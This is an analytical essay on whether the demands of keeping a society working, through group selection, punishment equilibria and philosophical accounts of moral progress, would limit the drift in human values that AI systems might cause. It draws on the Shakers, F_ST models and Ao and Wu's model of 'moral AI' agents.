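# Does functional pressure on societies limit the value changes that AI could cause?

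## What it would mean for social functioning to limit value change

Moral values differ between societies and change over time. Social scientists have long tried to explain this by what values do for the societies that hold them. On this view, values that make a society work badly tend to disappear, because people abandon them, because rivals with other values outgrow or conquer the society, or because the society dies out. If artificial intelligence (AI) systems come to influence what billions of people care about, the practical demands of keeping a society going might limit how far those people's values could change.

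The idea looks plausible in the case of the Shakers, a Christian movement that began in England in 1747 and reached America in 1774 under Ann Lee, who traced most of the world's evil to sexual desire. Members owned property in common. They were also celibate, so the movement could replace its dead only with converts and the orphans it raised. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *The Shakers Timeline*, membership peaked at around 4,000 to 4,500 in the mid-1800s, in more than twenty villages, and has declined ever since. Orphans rarely stayed once they turned eighteen. Adult recruits came and went too. Stein (1997), in *The "Not-So-Faithful" Believers*, found a constant stream of people in the village journals who stayed a few nights, a month or a winter, and thinks they probably outnumbered the lasting Shakers. June Carpenter, one of the last members, died on 3 November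 2026 at Sabbathday Lake in Maine, the only active community. Judging by the names in WGAN's *One of the Few Remaining Shakers Dies in New Gloucester at 88* (2026), two members and a novice remain.

Celibacy alone did not cause the Shakers' decline. The movement grew for some seventy years in America under the same rule, and the World Religions and Spirituality Project attributes the later decline partly to industrialisation, which offered more attractive ways to live. But the rule meant that the movement could not survive a fall in recruitment. The Shakers never gave up celibacy, though, and in the 1960s the leader of the Canterbury village even refused all new converts and urged Sabbathday Lake to do the same. Functional pressure took more than 170 years from the movement's peak to remove its members, without changing the rule. Slavery, by contrast, lasted for millennia in societies that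 fed themselves, raised children and won wars.

### Three claims of different strength

Functional pressure is the tendency of values to spread or vanish depending on how well the societies holding them feed, organise, reproduce and defend themselves. People who appeal to it may mean any of three claims. The weakest, the survival limit, is that values which make a society collapse or fail to replace its members do not last. The Shakers are evidence for this claim but not for the other two. The performance filter is the stronger claim that, among societies that survive, values which bring wealth, power or cohesion spread at the expense of others. The moral filter adds that these values tend to be morally better.

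For these claims to hold, functional pressure would have to limit value drift, meaning a change in what a society cares about or permits that nobody chose on reflection and that many people today would reject. A reform that people argue over and adopt for reasons is not drift, however large it is. Drift need not be a change for the worse, since people today may be wrong to reject it. But it worries those who write about AI and values, because no one would have decided on it.

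If AI companions led most people in a country to lose interest in having children, the survival limit would apply, but only over generations, and immigration could postpone it as converts did for the Shakers. If AI instead led the country to accept a permanent caste without rights, the survival limit would not apply as long as members of the caste ate, worked and had children. The performance filter might work against the caste system if the system left the country poorer or weaker than its neighbours, but favour it if the system made the country richer. So the performance filter limits some kinds of drift and accelerates others. Only the moral filter would be very reassuring, and it depends on the further premise that success and moral quality go together. That premise would have to hold in an economy full of AI systems, whether or not it held in the past.

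Some values escape all three because they have no effect on how a society performs. AI could change these values by any amount without meeting functional pressure. Concern for the suffering of wild animals and respect for the wishes of the dead are perhaps examples, since it is hard to see a country losing a war or a market over either. There could be many such values, and concern for beings that cannot trade, vote or fight seems especially likely to be one.

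### When a useful effect explains a practice

All these claims explain the presence of a value by its effects. Philosophers have long distrusted such explanations, because an effect comes after its cause. A standard example is the rain ceremonies of the Hopi, a Native American people. The sociologist Robert Merton observed that the ceremonies bring the group's scattered members together and so strengthen its identity. Even if he was right, that may not be why the Hopi hold them.

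Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, took the reasoning apart in a 1959 essay, and Cummins, in *Functional analysis*, goes through Hempel's schema step by step. Applied to the ceremonies, it runs as follows:

1. The society functions adequately in its circumstances.
2. It functions adequately only if it meets a certain need, here cohesion.
3. If the society held the ceremonies, they would meet that need.
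4. Therefore the society holds the ceremonies.

The conclusion does not follow, because a yearly feast or a feud with the neighbours might produce the same cohesion. The premises establish only that something meets the need. To infer the ceremonies in particular, one would have to show that nothing else could meet it, which is rarely possible. Hempel's point also applies to the hope that functional pressure will keep values in place. Every lasting society may need cohesion, but fear of a tyrant might supply it as well as mutual respect does, so a society could keep meeting that need while its values changed radically.

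Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, asked what would have to be true for a useful effect to explain anything. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation*, a summary of Elster's argument, separates two principles that Elster criticised. The stronger one, which goes back to the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, holds that every social practice has useful effects and exists because of them. The weaker one, after Merton, holds that where a practice has useful effects that nobody intended or noticed, those effects explain it. Both ignore the possibility that the benefit is an accident. In Elster's own schema, a practice X is explained by its function Y for a group Z only if:

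- Y is an effect of X;
- Y benefits Z;
- the people who produce X do not intend Y;
- the people in Z do not recognise that X causes Y;
- Y maintains X by a causal feedback loop that passes through Z.

Functionalists have usually shown that a practice has a benefit but assumed the feedback loop. Elster's *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982) applied this objection to Marxists, who explained the acts of the state by the interests of capital. Elster complained that they also switched time scales to protect their theory. If a law hurt capitalists now, they said that it protected capitalism in the long run, so no law could count against the theory. Anyone who says that selection will eventually remove each bad value that persists can dismiss counterevidence in the same way.

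The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended the Marxists. He read Marx's theory of history as saying that a society has the economic structure it has because that structure helps its productive powers to grow. Cohen agreed that an effect cannot explain its own cause. On his account, the structure comes about because of a disposition the society already has, namely that such a structure would promote growth if adopted. Evidence for a law of that kind can come from many cases in which the structure appears when it would be useful and fails to appear when it would not, even if nobody yet knows the mechanism. The seminar notes *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004) discuss Cohen's example of the giraffe, whose long neck one might reasonably explain by its usefulness in feeding without yet knowing how usefulness produces long necks. They also quote the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who thought that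 a wide variety of social, psychological and biological processes could supply the mechanism.

Cohen seems right that one can know why before knowing how. But the evidence is easier to misread in history than with giraffes. Wealth, for example, may make a society both more tolerant and better able to profit from tolerance, so that the two occur together even though the profit doesn't explain the tolerance. AI adds a further difficulty, because a pattern found in past societies is a guide to the future only if whatever produced it still operates, and one cannot judge that without knowing what produced it. So Elster's demand for a mechanism applies to this question even if Cohen is right about explanation in general. Most later philosophers also asked for a mechanism. McLaughlin (2009), in *Self-Reproducing Systems*, describes an explicit feedback condition as the field's significant advance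 after Hempel.

### What selection between societies requires

Feedback can work through people's understanding, as when a government sees that a policy fails and drops it, or sees that a neighbour's policy works and copies it. Selection is the form of feedback that doesn't require anyone to understand what works, which is why functionalists appeal to it. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described it as a mechanism that sorts a society's institutions in each period and "screens through" to the next those best adapted to their roles. Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, doubted that such a mechanism exists beyond what individuals do, and argued that any explanation of this type would be a special case of explaining a pattern by the combined actions of many people. If that is correct, the screening has to consist of ordinary events such as migration, imitation,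 conquest and the raising of children, and one can ask whether each happens often enough to have that effect.

Selection between societies can shape values only if several conditions hold. Societies must differ in the values in question, because selection cannot favor some values over others if every society holds the same ones. Each society must also pass its values on fairly faithfully, whether to its children, to newcomers or to imitators. If the young hold views unrelated to those of the old, a society's success does not spread the values that produced it. Finally, differences in success must depend on the values. A country that prospers because it has oil will spread its customs whether or not they are useful.

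The last condition is enough time. If one society in a hundred holds a value that lets such societies multiply 10 per cent faster per generation than the others, the ratio of holders to non-holders grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. The value then takes about 96 generations, or some 2,400 years, to reach ninety-nine societies in a hundred. With an advantage of 1 per cent it takes about 23,000 years, and with no advantage the ratio does not change. Imitation can be much quicker, since a society can copy a neighbour without waiting for other societies to die out. But imitation depends on people's judgement of what made the neighbour succeed, and they may judge wrongly.

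### Functional for whom

A value can "work" for a whole society or only for some of the people in it. *Functional explanation and evolutionary social science* cites both Émile Durkheim's view that the division of labour exists to promote the solidarity of society as a whole and Marx's view that the state serves the interests of the ruling class. A value can increase a society's power, keep its rulers in place or improve its members' lives, but doing one of these doesn't guarantee the others. Unlimited conscription may win a war but harm the conscripts. A ban on criticising the king protects him but may weaken the kingdom by hiding its mistakes.

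Competition between societies acts most directly on power, meaning population, wealth and arms. It affects members' welfare only to the extent that power depends on that welfare, for instance where healthy and willing workers make a country stronger. Rulers can keep up a norm that harms everyone else as long as they control its enforcement and no stronger rival appears. Inferring the moral filter from the performance filter is tempting largely because "a society that functions well" can mean either a strong society or a good one.

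A change in values is also different from a change in practice, and functional pressure acts on practice. Beliefs that never alter what anyone does cannot make a society richer or poorer. Births might fall in one country because housing has become expensive, and in another because people have stopped wanting children. The census figures and the functional pressure would look the same in both. If rents come down, the birth rate may recover in the first country, where people still want children, but it will not in the second. So it can be a mistake to infer values from conduct, or to expect pressure on conduct to restore a value.

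### How AI could cause value drift

The most obvious way AI could change values is persuasion. An AI system can argue for a view with one person, or a government or company can use it to argue with millions at once. Companionship and advice could have a similar effect without anyone intending it. Someone who consults the same assistant about every quarrel and every decision about their children may pick up its standards, much as people pick up their friends' standards. Where a few systems serve most of the population, a slight leaning in one system influences many people in the same direction. Control of the media is a third way, because those who run the systems that write, select and rank what people see can leave some ideas out entirely.

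AI could change a society's practices by changing economic incentives, without persuading anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI will offer more competitive alternatives to people in almost every role, from labour and decision making to art and companionship. In their example, a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. Practice would change before opinion did, and opinion might follow as people came to see the new arrangement as normal. AI agents that hire, negotiate, lend and moderate debate could go further, changing what a society permits even if no person's beliefs change.

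These routes would affect the conditions for selection as well as values. If a handful of AI systems advised people in every country, societies would become more alike, leaving less variation for selection to act on. A change in incentives would also change which values help a society succeed. Kulveit and colleagues think that even the survival limit could stop holding. They write that abhorrent systems in the past still relied on people, and so eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. A system that no longer relied on people could survive without meeting those needs.

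## Mathematical models of how norms survive competition between groups

Researchers usually call selection between societies cultural group selection. According to this theory, norms spread because the groups that hold them outlast or outgrow other groups, attract members from them or are copied by them. Charles Darwin described the basic idea in the 1870s, when he wrote that a tribe with many brave, loyal and sympathetic people would defeat most other tribes. Later researchers developed mathematical models of the idea, which can be used to study how strong the pressure is and which norms it does not affect.

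### How norms pass from group to group

In 2016 Richerson, Baldini and colleagues distinguished three processes of cultural group selection in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*. In natural selection between groups, a norm helps a group to grow, found new settlements, avoid internal strife or win wars, and the group gradually replaces others. For example, the Hutterites, an Anabaptist movement in North America, live communally as the Shakers did, but their norms favour large families and few of them leave, so their numbers have grown very quickly. In selective imitation, people in a struggling group notice that their neighbours do better and adopt some of their customs, especially if influential members go first. In selective migration, people leave a group that works badly for one that works well, as many now leave countries with weak rule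 of law for countries where it is stronger.

Each process favours a different kind of success. War and population growth favour power and numbers. Imitation favours whatever onlookers can see and admire, and they may see a rival's wealth but not the misery of its labourers. Migration comes closest to the moral filter, because people move to places where they expect to live better. But it reflects only the wishes of people free to leave, which usually excluded slaves and serfs.

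All three processes depend on differences between groups but also reduce them, since a group that has copied its neighbour no longer differs from it. Ordinary contact also reduces these differences. Suppose two groups are equally large, 85 per cent of one and 15 per cent of the other follow a norm, and in every generation 5 per cent of each group moves to the other and keeps its habits. After seven generations the shares are about 67 and 33 per cent. Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, give this mixing as the main reason why selection between large groups of animals is hard to make work for genes, because the groups become too similar unless migration is very low.

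Migration erodes cultural differences between groups less than genetic ones, because newcomers can adopt local habits. Richerson and colleagues list several reasons why newcomers usually do so. People tend to copy whatever is common around them and whoever has the most prestige locally. Many customs benefit people only if their neighbours share them, and neighbours punish odd behaviour. Accent, dress and religion mark who belongs, and children notice these marks early. In one experiment, preschool children preferred to learn from people who shared their accent. Institutions are also hard for outsiders to copy, since even insiders seldom know all the unwritten rules that make a court or a market work. AI systems that translate any language and explain any country's institutions might remove some of these barriers. Good ideas would then spread faster, but groups would also have less to distinguish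 them.

### How different the groups must be

The models measure these differences with F_ST, a statistic that the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced for genes. It is the share of a trait's total variation that lies between groups rather than within them. F_ST is 0 if every group contains the same mixture of people, and 1 if each group is uniform but the groups differ.

The hard case for group selection is a norm that disadvantages the person who follows it, such as defending the village. Suppose following the norm lowers a person's payoff by c, and every member of a group, follower or not, gains b times the share of the group that follows it. Within any one group, followers then do worse than non-followers by c. But followers tend to live in groups with many other followers, so on average they receive more of the benefit. The share of followers in the average follower's group exceeds the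 share in the average non-follower's group by exactly F_ST. Across the whole population, followers therefore do better if b × F_ST is greater than c. Beheim and Bell (2024), in *Why cultural distance can promote*, write this condition as F_ST > c/b and trace it to the biologist W. D. Hamilton.

Richerson and colleagues put the same condition in terms of the ratio of group benefit to individual cost:

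B/c > (1 − F_ST)/F_ST

The two versions agree if B is the benefit that remains after the cost, b − c. The table gives the ratio for three values of F_ST, each with an example of two groups of equal size that differ by that amount.

| F_ST | Followers in the two groups | Benefit needed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 55% and 45% | 99 |
| 0.1 | 66% and 34% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 85% and 15% | 1 |

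If a whole group follows the norm, each member gives up c and still ends up better off by B. So at an F_ST of 0.01, the norm spreads only if B is more than 99 times c. A norm that keeps out an invader who would kill everybody might meet that condition, but few everyday norms could. A norm that requires no sacrifice spreads much more easily, because any benefit to the group is enough.

Richerson and colleagues used opinion surveys to compute F_ST for 29 comparisons between real groups. The lowest value, 0.008, comes from a 2003 poll that asked Democrats and Republicans in Georgia whether the United States should spend $15 billion on the AIDS epidemic in Africa. The highest, 0.612, comes from a 2008 survey that asked Saudis and Lebanese how large a part clergy should play in politics. The same two countries differed almost as much over women's right to work outside the home, at 0.591. The median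 is 0.065, and at that value group selection favours a norm only if its benefit to the group is more than 14 times the sacrifice it requires. Bell, Richerson and McElreath found in 2009 that cultural F_ST between neighbouring peoples is roughly ten times genetic F_ST, so group selection can act much more strongly on cultural differences than on genetic ones.

That is a good argument against dismissing cultural group selection because the genetic kind rarely works, but it's weaker as evidence that the filter is powerful. Only two of the 29 comparisons are between countries, and both concern Saudi Arabia and Lebanon. Nearly all the rest compare political camps, religions or ethnic groups, which compete for members and influence but seldom replace one another as a conquering tribe might. Ross and Atkinson (2016) also dispute that large F_ST values are evidence of group structure, citing research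 on spatial patterns. For example, if customs change gradually across a continent, two distant villages will differ a great deal even though there is no boundary between groups.

Under this condition, the filter weakens quickly as cultures grow more alike, at least for norms that carry a cost for their followers. Halving the gap between two groups cuts F_ST to a quarter. Suppose 66 per cent of people in one country and 34 per cent in another hold a value, and advice from the same AI system moves these shares to 58 and 42 per cent. The benefit the value must bring per unit of cost then rises from about 9 to about 38. A value that competition once favoured could start to decline, even though it was as useful as before and no one had argued against it.

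AI could instead raise F_ST. If every country ran its own system and citizens came to agree with it, opinion would become more uniform within countries but still differ between them. Competition between countries would then act more strongly on whatever values the systems' owners had picked.

### Punishment can keep almost any norm in place

In the models so far, following the norm has been a disadvantage, offset only by the company of other followers. Most societies change this by punishing people who disobey. The main result of *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* (Boyd and Richerson, 1992) is that punishment can stabilise any behaviour if it does little harm to those who punish and a lot of harm to those they punish.

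In a simplified example, obeying a norm costs each person in a village of 20 two units, and each of the other 19 villagers fines anyone who disobeys 0.5 units. Disobeying saves 2 units but brings 9.5 in fines, so villagers do better by obeying. The village is in equilibrium, meaning that no one gains by changing their behaviour if everyone else keeps theirs the same. This holds whatever the norm is for, so villagers will obey whether it requires them to clear the irrigation ditches or to burn part of the harvest.

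The norm may even leave every villager worse off. Suppose that each person's obedience also costs every other villager 1. If all obey, everyone loses 21, while without the norm nobody would lose anything. A villager who alone disobeyed would still lose 19 from the others' obedience and 9.5 in fines, or 28.5 in total, so each villager obeys. Most villagers don't have to believe in the norm, either. Five who are willing to fine can make the other fifteen obey, even if all fifteen want the norm gone, because the five fines total 2.5 and obeying costs a villager only 2.

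The example assumes that people will punish, but punishing takes time and makes enemies. If imposing a fine lowers the punisher's payoff by 0.1, a villager who obeys but never fines anyone avoids that loss and still benefits from the order that others enforce. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe this as a new version of the original problem. Where punishers privately gain more than they lose, punishment may increase at first, but it cannot rise above a modest frequency while others can leave the punishing to them.

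One solution is to punish people who don't punish. Suppose someone breaks the norm, one villager doesn't punish him, and the remaining 18 fine that villager 0.5 each. The villager has saved 0.1 by not punishing and lost 9. Someone must then punish those who fail to fine the villager, and so on without end. A rule that treats any failure to punish as an offence covers all of these levels. When nearly everyone obeys, people rarely have to punish an offender, and even more rarely someone who let an offender off, so a slight tendency to do what most others do may be enough to sustain punishment at the higher levels.

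Starting a system of punishment is harder than keeping it going, because a lone punisher in a village without the norm would have to fine nineteen people. Scientific American's *Punishing Cheaters Promotes the Evolution of Cooperation* describes a 2010 model by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles in which cooperation can evolve if enough members punish cheats together. The need for many people to act together also protects bad norms once they exist. In the village of 20, disobeying becomes worthwhile only when fewer than four people still impose fines, so at least seventeen would have to stop at about the same time.

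Experiments suggest that people sometimes punish conduct that helps the group. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran a public goods game in 16 societies. Players chose how much to contribute to a common pool that benefited the whole group, and could then punish one another. As Richerson and colleagues report, groups from societies that reached high cooperation over the ten rounds often punished people who contributed little. In some societies, though, players also punished people who contributed a lot, and cooperation there stayed low. These societies scored lower on indices of civic cooperation and the rule of law, which the experimenters built from the World Values Survey.

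The models explain cooperation by assuming that people are ready to punish, but in the ten-round game this readiness sometimes worked against cooperation. The game is too short to show whether a society would keep a harmful norm for generations. The survey scores suggest that societies where people punish generosity may function worse in other respects, so competition between groups could select against this behaviour.

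### How competition could choose among equilibria

Punishment makes harmful norms possible, but it also makes competition between groups more effective. It keeps behaviour uniform within each group while allowing groups to differ, so F_ST, the share of variation that lies between groups, can be close to 1 for strictly enforced norms. Migrants do not dilute the norm, because they face the same punishment as everyone else. Once breaking the norm is worse for an individual than following it, those who follow it no longer do worse than other members of their group. Competition between groups then only has to favour groups in which the norm is useful, without also having to overcome self-interest.

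Suppose ten villages all enforce their norms with fines large enough that no villager gains by disobeying. Five require villagers to clear ditches, which leaves each villager better off by 1 after subtracting the effort. The other five require villagers to burn grain, which leaves each villager worse off by 2. The villages that clear ditches can feed more children, equip more fighters and attract more newcomers, so their norm should become more common over time.

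Something like this may be happening in a Tanzanian village where two ethnic groups, the Sukuma and the Pimbwe, live side by side. In an experiment that Richerson and colleagues describe, one player offered another a share of some money, and the second could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. The Sukuma made some of the highest average offers ever measured, while the Pimbwe made quite low ones. The Sukuma also provide public goods more effectively, have an elaborate system of village government that the Pimbwe lack, and are expanding.

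It does not follow that the system of government caused the expansion. Pat Barclay and Daniel Krupp, in a commentary on Richerson and colleagues, insist on evidence that a group's trait directly caused its success. In an example they take from the biologist George Williams, a herd of deer is fast because selection favoured speed in each deer, not in the herd. Barclay and Krupp accept that group selection works where people succeed or fail together, like the crew of a sinking warship, but think this is rare. This view seems too strict for heavily enforced norms, since the villagers who burn grain do share a fate. But it is fair to ask for evidence of direct causation in any particular case.

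Another commentary, by Dorsa Amir, Matthew Jordan and David Rand, points out that groups can reach a good equilibrium without competing with each other. If members vote on a contribution that everyone must then make, even selfish members have reason to vote for a useful one, because they know nobody can free-ride. People in this example understand what they are doing and choose it. Selection between groups matters most for norms whose effects no one understands, or which those in charge do not want to change.

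### When competition fails to remove a bad norm

Chance may lead many groups into the worse of two equilibria. Game theorists illustrate this with the stag hunt, which comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Suppose hunters are paired at random. Two who both hunt stag get 5 each, one who hunts stag alone gets nothing, and one who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other does. Hunting stag has the higher average payoff only if more than 60 per cent of the group does it, because 60 per cent of 5 is 3. A group that starts from a random mixture is therefore more likely to end up hunting hare, although everyone would do better if all hunted stag.

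Competition between groups can correct this if the groups differ enough. Under Beheim and Bell's formula, if 40 per cent of all hunters pursue stag, stag hunting spreads when F_ST is above one third. If only 10 per cent do, F_ST has to be above 0.56. When every group contains the same mixture, stag hunting declines everywhere and there is no successful group left to copy. So making cultures more alike weakens selection between groups for this kind of norm too.

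Differences between groups help only some norms. Beheim and Bell show that where people only need to do the same thing, such as drive on the same side of the road, large differences between groups slow the spread of the more common convention. Differences can also hinder a division of labour, where people gain by meeting others who do something else. An AI system that made such conventions uniform would not remove a useful safeguard. The worry about uniformity applies to norms that require a sacrifice or that benefit people only when most follow them.

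Even groups that differ may coexist for a very long time. Cristina Acedo-Carmona and Antoni Gomila, who also commented on Richerson and colleagues, did fieldwork in northern Ghana and in Oaxaca, Mexico, each home to many ethnic groups. They argue that if competition selected among cultures, the more successful ones should have absorbed or displaced the others. Instead, the groups have kept their languages and identities through a long history of contact, although some have more status and wealth. People also cooperated mostly within small circles of trust rather than with their whole ethnic group. Elster's objection applies to the possible reply that the process needs more time.

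Groups often fail to copy a neighbour's norms, partly because they misjudge what made the neighbour succeed. Another difficulty, Richerson and colleagues note, is that an outsider can rarely see all of an institution's rules working together, and cannot try it out alone because it works only once enough people take part. When groups do replace an institution, they tend to choose something they already know. Genoese merchants long relied on personal reputation to keep one another honest, until they grew too rich and busy to keep track of reputations. They then adopted a formal legal system modelled on Roman law, which they knew from the Church.

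A norm may also harm people without weakening the group. Suppose the fines in a village keep five people in unpaid service and the other fifteen grow rich on their labour. The village may well outgrow and outfight its neighbours, and competition then spreads the arrangement. Such a village is in a repugnant equilibrium, one that lasts although it is morally terrible. The models of punishment give no reason to think such equilibria are unlikely, and the models of competition give one only if the equilibria make the group weaker.

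Finally, competition has to remove harmful norms faster than new ones appear. Suppose that in each generation 1 per cent of the groups with a useful norm slip into a harmful one, while competition replaces 10 per cent of the groups that have the harmful norm with copies of the better groups. The harmful norm then settles at about 9 per cent of groups. If groups slip ten times as often and competition is no stronger, it settles at 50 per cent. According to Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, institutions changed so slowly for most of history that individuals could hardly notice, whereas today they can. AI may speed up this change further. It could also speed up imitation, but population growth and migration would still take years or generations, so competition that kept up with past changes in values might not keep up with future ones.

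### When people can choose an AI that must cooperate

Competition between individuals in the same population also puts pressure on values, and AI could change the direction of that pressure. In *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, Ao and Wu (2026) model people who let AI agents deal with strangers on their behalf. Each person chooses either a "moral AI" agent, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained agent, which may also defect. Both sides can see which kind the other has chosen.

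The agents play a prisoner's dilemma. In Ao and Wu's numerical example, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Selfish agents care only about these material payoffs, so they defect whenever they can. Conditional cooperators place an extra value of 3 on mutual cooperation, which brings it to 6, so they would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. But they don't want to be exploited. Agents can't tell which type a stranger is.

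Without AI, a conditional cooperator who thinks the stranger will cooperate with probability p expects a payoff of 6p from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is better only if p is above one half. Selfish people never cooperate, so cooperation requires at least half the population to be conditional cooperators. Below that share, everyone defects and gets 1, so conditional cooperators do no worse than selfish people, and their preference has no effect on what they do.

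Moral AI lowers the threshold because it lets its user prove to a stranger that she will cooperate. Suppose nobody has adopted it yet. If a conditional cooperator adopts it, she and another conditional cooperator will both cooperate instead of both defecting, which she values as a gain of 5. Against a selfish person, she gets 0 instead of 1. Adoption is worthwhile if 5 times the share of conditional cooperators exceeds the share of selfish people, that is, if conditional cooperators make up more than one sixth of the population. In the basic model, selfish people never adopt moral AI, since it would stop them from defecting.

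When conditional cooperators make up one third of the population, none of them would cooperate without AI, but 60 per cent adopt moral AI. These users cooperate with all conditional cooperators but lose out to selfish people, and earn 1 on average in material terms. Conditional cooperators who keep the unconstrained AI cooperate with the users and defect against everyone else, and earn 1.4. Selfish people exploit the users and earn 1.8. There is more cooperation, and nobody is materially worse off than before, when everyone earned 1, but selfish people gain the most.

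Ao and Wu assume, as is standard in models of this type, that preferences become more common when the people who hold them earn more. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls until it reaches one sixth, at which point nobody uses moral AI and everyone defects again. A population that started with one third conditional cooperators ends with no more cooperation than it had at first, and it has lost half of its conditional cooperators, all of whom it would have kept without moral AI.

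Ao and Wu prove that selection favours selfish people whenever the share of conditional cooperators is above one sixth, as long as the population contains both types. When their share is above one half, conditional cooperators can cooperate without AI, and they already do worse than selfish people as a result. Without AI, their share would fall no further than one half, because cooperation would then stop. If moral AI is available, their share can keep falling towards one sixth.

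Fewer cooperators disappear when the constraint is less visible. If each person notices the other's choice of AI only half the time, adopting moral AI is worthwhile only while the share of cooperators is above one third, so their decline stops there. If the constraint sometimes fails, leaving the user free to defect in one case out of ten, moral AI remains worthwhile until the share of cooperators falls to about 15.5 per cent, so slightly more of them disappear.

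A right to refuse the interaction can change the outcome. Suppose that people who refuse get a fixed payoff between 0 and 3. In one equilibrium, everyone uses moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people adopt it too, because otherwise no one will deal with them. Both types earn 3, so the share of conditional cooperators stays the same. But Ao and Wu show that other equilibria still favour selfish people. If refusing yields 0.5, some of these equilibria exist even when conditional cooperators make up between one twelfth and one sixth of the population, a range in which nobody would use moral AI in the basic model. Conditional cooperators don't earn more than selfish people in any equilibrium, so refusal can stop their decline but can't reverse it.

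The model leaves out reputation and repeated dealings, both of which help cooperators in real life, and it doesn't estimate how long the decline would take. Still, it describes a clear way that values could drift without anyone arguing against cooperation or deciding that people should care about it less. In the model, the technology that changes people's values does exactly what its users want.

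The model also has no competition between populations. A population that refused to deal with unconstrained AI would earn 3 per member, while one where moral AI had died out would earn 1, so competition between them could spread the habit of refusing. Some populations would first have to adopt the habit, and then stay separate enough from the others for it to give them an advantage.

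## Philosophical accounts of moral progress as better social functioning

Competition between groups can spread bad norms as well as good ones, so other support is needed for the moral filter, the claim that the values that help a society perform well tend to be morally better. Several philosophers have tried to provide that support by arguing that treating people badly is itself a kind of social malfunction. They disagree about what the malfunction is and what corrects it.

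### Unrest and the interests of excluded groups

Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts with a roof that collapsed under snow because its rafters were two inches by six when they ought to have been two by eight. The word "ought" can appear in this explanation because snow brings down roofs that fall short of the standard. Railton thinks moral standards can explain events too, provided that something in society works against arrangements that fall short of them.

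His own standard is social rationality. An arrangement is right to the extent that people would approve of it if they had full and vivid information and gave equal weight to the interests of everyone affected. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A society gives little weight to the interests of some group, such as serfs or a religious minority.
2. This creates a potential for unrest, even if everyone believes the society is just. Morale falls, people feel alienated and authority becomes less effective.
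3. When circumstances allow, the group and its allies press for more recognition.
4. Their pressure moves norms towards counting more people's interests, and so towards social rationality.

The feedback here comes from conflict within a society and doesn't depend on a rival society doing better. People also don't have to aim at a fairer system. Railton cites historians who found that long-suffering groups often rebel only when they are about to lose a customary right. They want the old arrangement back, but their unrest helps produce a new one that takes more account of them. This has happened in very hierarchical societies as well as in democracies.

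Harm to a group creates pressure for change only to the extent that the group can impose losses on others. Suppose that keeping a minority out of well-paid work brings the majority 100 a year, but strikes and riots would cost the majority 150, and enough police to prevent them would cost 120. The majority is then better off ending the exclusion. If the minority is too scattered to organise and its unrest costs only 30, the majority is better off continuing the exclusion, even though the minority suffers just as much.

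Railton accepts limits of this kind. A group may be too weak or scattered to act, or may face overwhelming repression. Its members may also have learned not to want what would be good for them, and so feel no frustration. New World plantation slavery arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years. Railton thinks one could claim at most an uneven long-run trend towards including groups that can mobilise to some degree, and he adds that one should expect the opposite in other circumstances.

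This is a conditional version of the moral filter. It gives little support to the performance filter, because Railton thinks an unjust society may be less productive, by wasting people's abilities, or more productive, by extracting more labour at less cost.

Railton's theory predicts that rules against violence, theft and broken promises should develop early, because almost anyone can attack, rob or deceive someone else, and almost anyone can be a victim. Rules against slavery, caste and the subordination of women should come later, because the people who would benefit from these rules have much less power. This prediction fits history fairly well, although Railton already knew the history when he proposed the theory.

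Joshua Cohen (1997), in *The arc of the moral universe*, made a related argument about slavery. (He is not the G. A. Cohen who defended functional explanation in Marx.) Its steps are:

1. Slavery conflicts with slaves' basic interests in material well-being, autonomy and dignity.
2. Slavery is unjust because of this conflict, since slaves could not freely and reasonably agree to it.
3. The same conflict makes slavery harder to maintain, because slaves resist at a cost to their owners and other people come to oppose the practice on moral grounds.
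4. The injustice of slavery is therefore part of the reason why it ended.

The feedback mechanism is resistance by slaves and moral opposition from people who were never slaves. If Cohen's argument works, it supports a moral filter on institutions, since injustice makes them less likely to last. One could object that the conflict of interests alone explains why slavery ended, and that calling slavery unjust adds nothing to the explanation. Cohen can answer that abolitionists with no stake in the matter acted because they saw that slavery was unjust. How much each kind of opposition contributed is a historical question.

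Michael Blake (2012), in a review of Cohen's *The Arc of the Moral Universe and Other Essays*, doubts that knowing an institution is unjust helps much in predicting whether it will survive, because people can usually persuade themselves that it is just. Blake considers economic inequality in the United States unjust, yet many of those who lose from it vote against policies that would reduce it. He also points out that an institution can disappear in name only. After federal troops withdrew from the American South, the Jim Crow system of racial segregation brought back much of what had made slavery repugnant.

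Cohen could reply that Jim Crow ended too, but it lasted until the 1960s, about a century after emancipation. Even if injustice always creates some pressure against itself, that pressure may not help people who die before it succeeds.

### Ethics as a remedy for failures of altruism

Philip Kitcher's *The Ethical Project* (2011) describes ethics as a social technology, something people invented to solve a problem and have kept modifying. Our distant ancestors cared about one another enough to live in groups, but not enough to do so peacefully. Kitcher calls the cases in which they ignored one another's needs altruism failures. In outline, he argues that:

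1. Altruism failures caused conflicts that made life in a group tense and fragile.
2. People became able to follow shared rules, and groups worked out rules together.
3. Rules that remedied altruism failures made group life go better, so groups kept them and other groups took them up.
4. Remedying altruism failures is therefore the original function of ethics, and ethics progresses when it performs its functions better.

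The feedback comes partly from discussion, as people notice that a rule causes trouble and change it, and partly from competition between groups with different rules. Kitcher's theory supports the moral filter, but partly by definition, because progress just means that the technology works better. A group may also succeed for reasons unrelated to altruism. Strict sharing rules could keep the peace among warriors and make them better at plundering their neighbours, and competition would then spread both the rules and the plundering.

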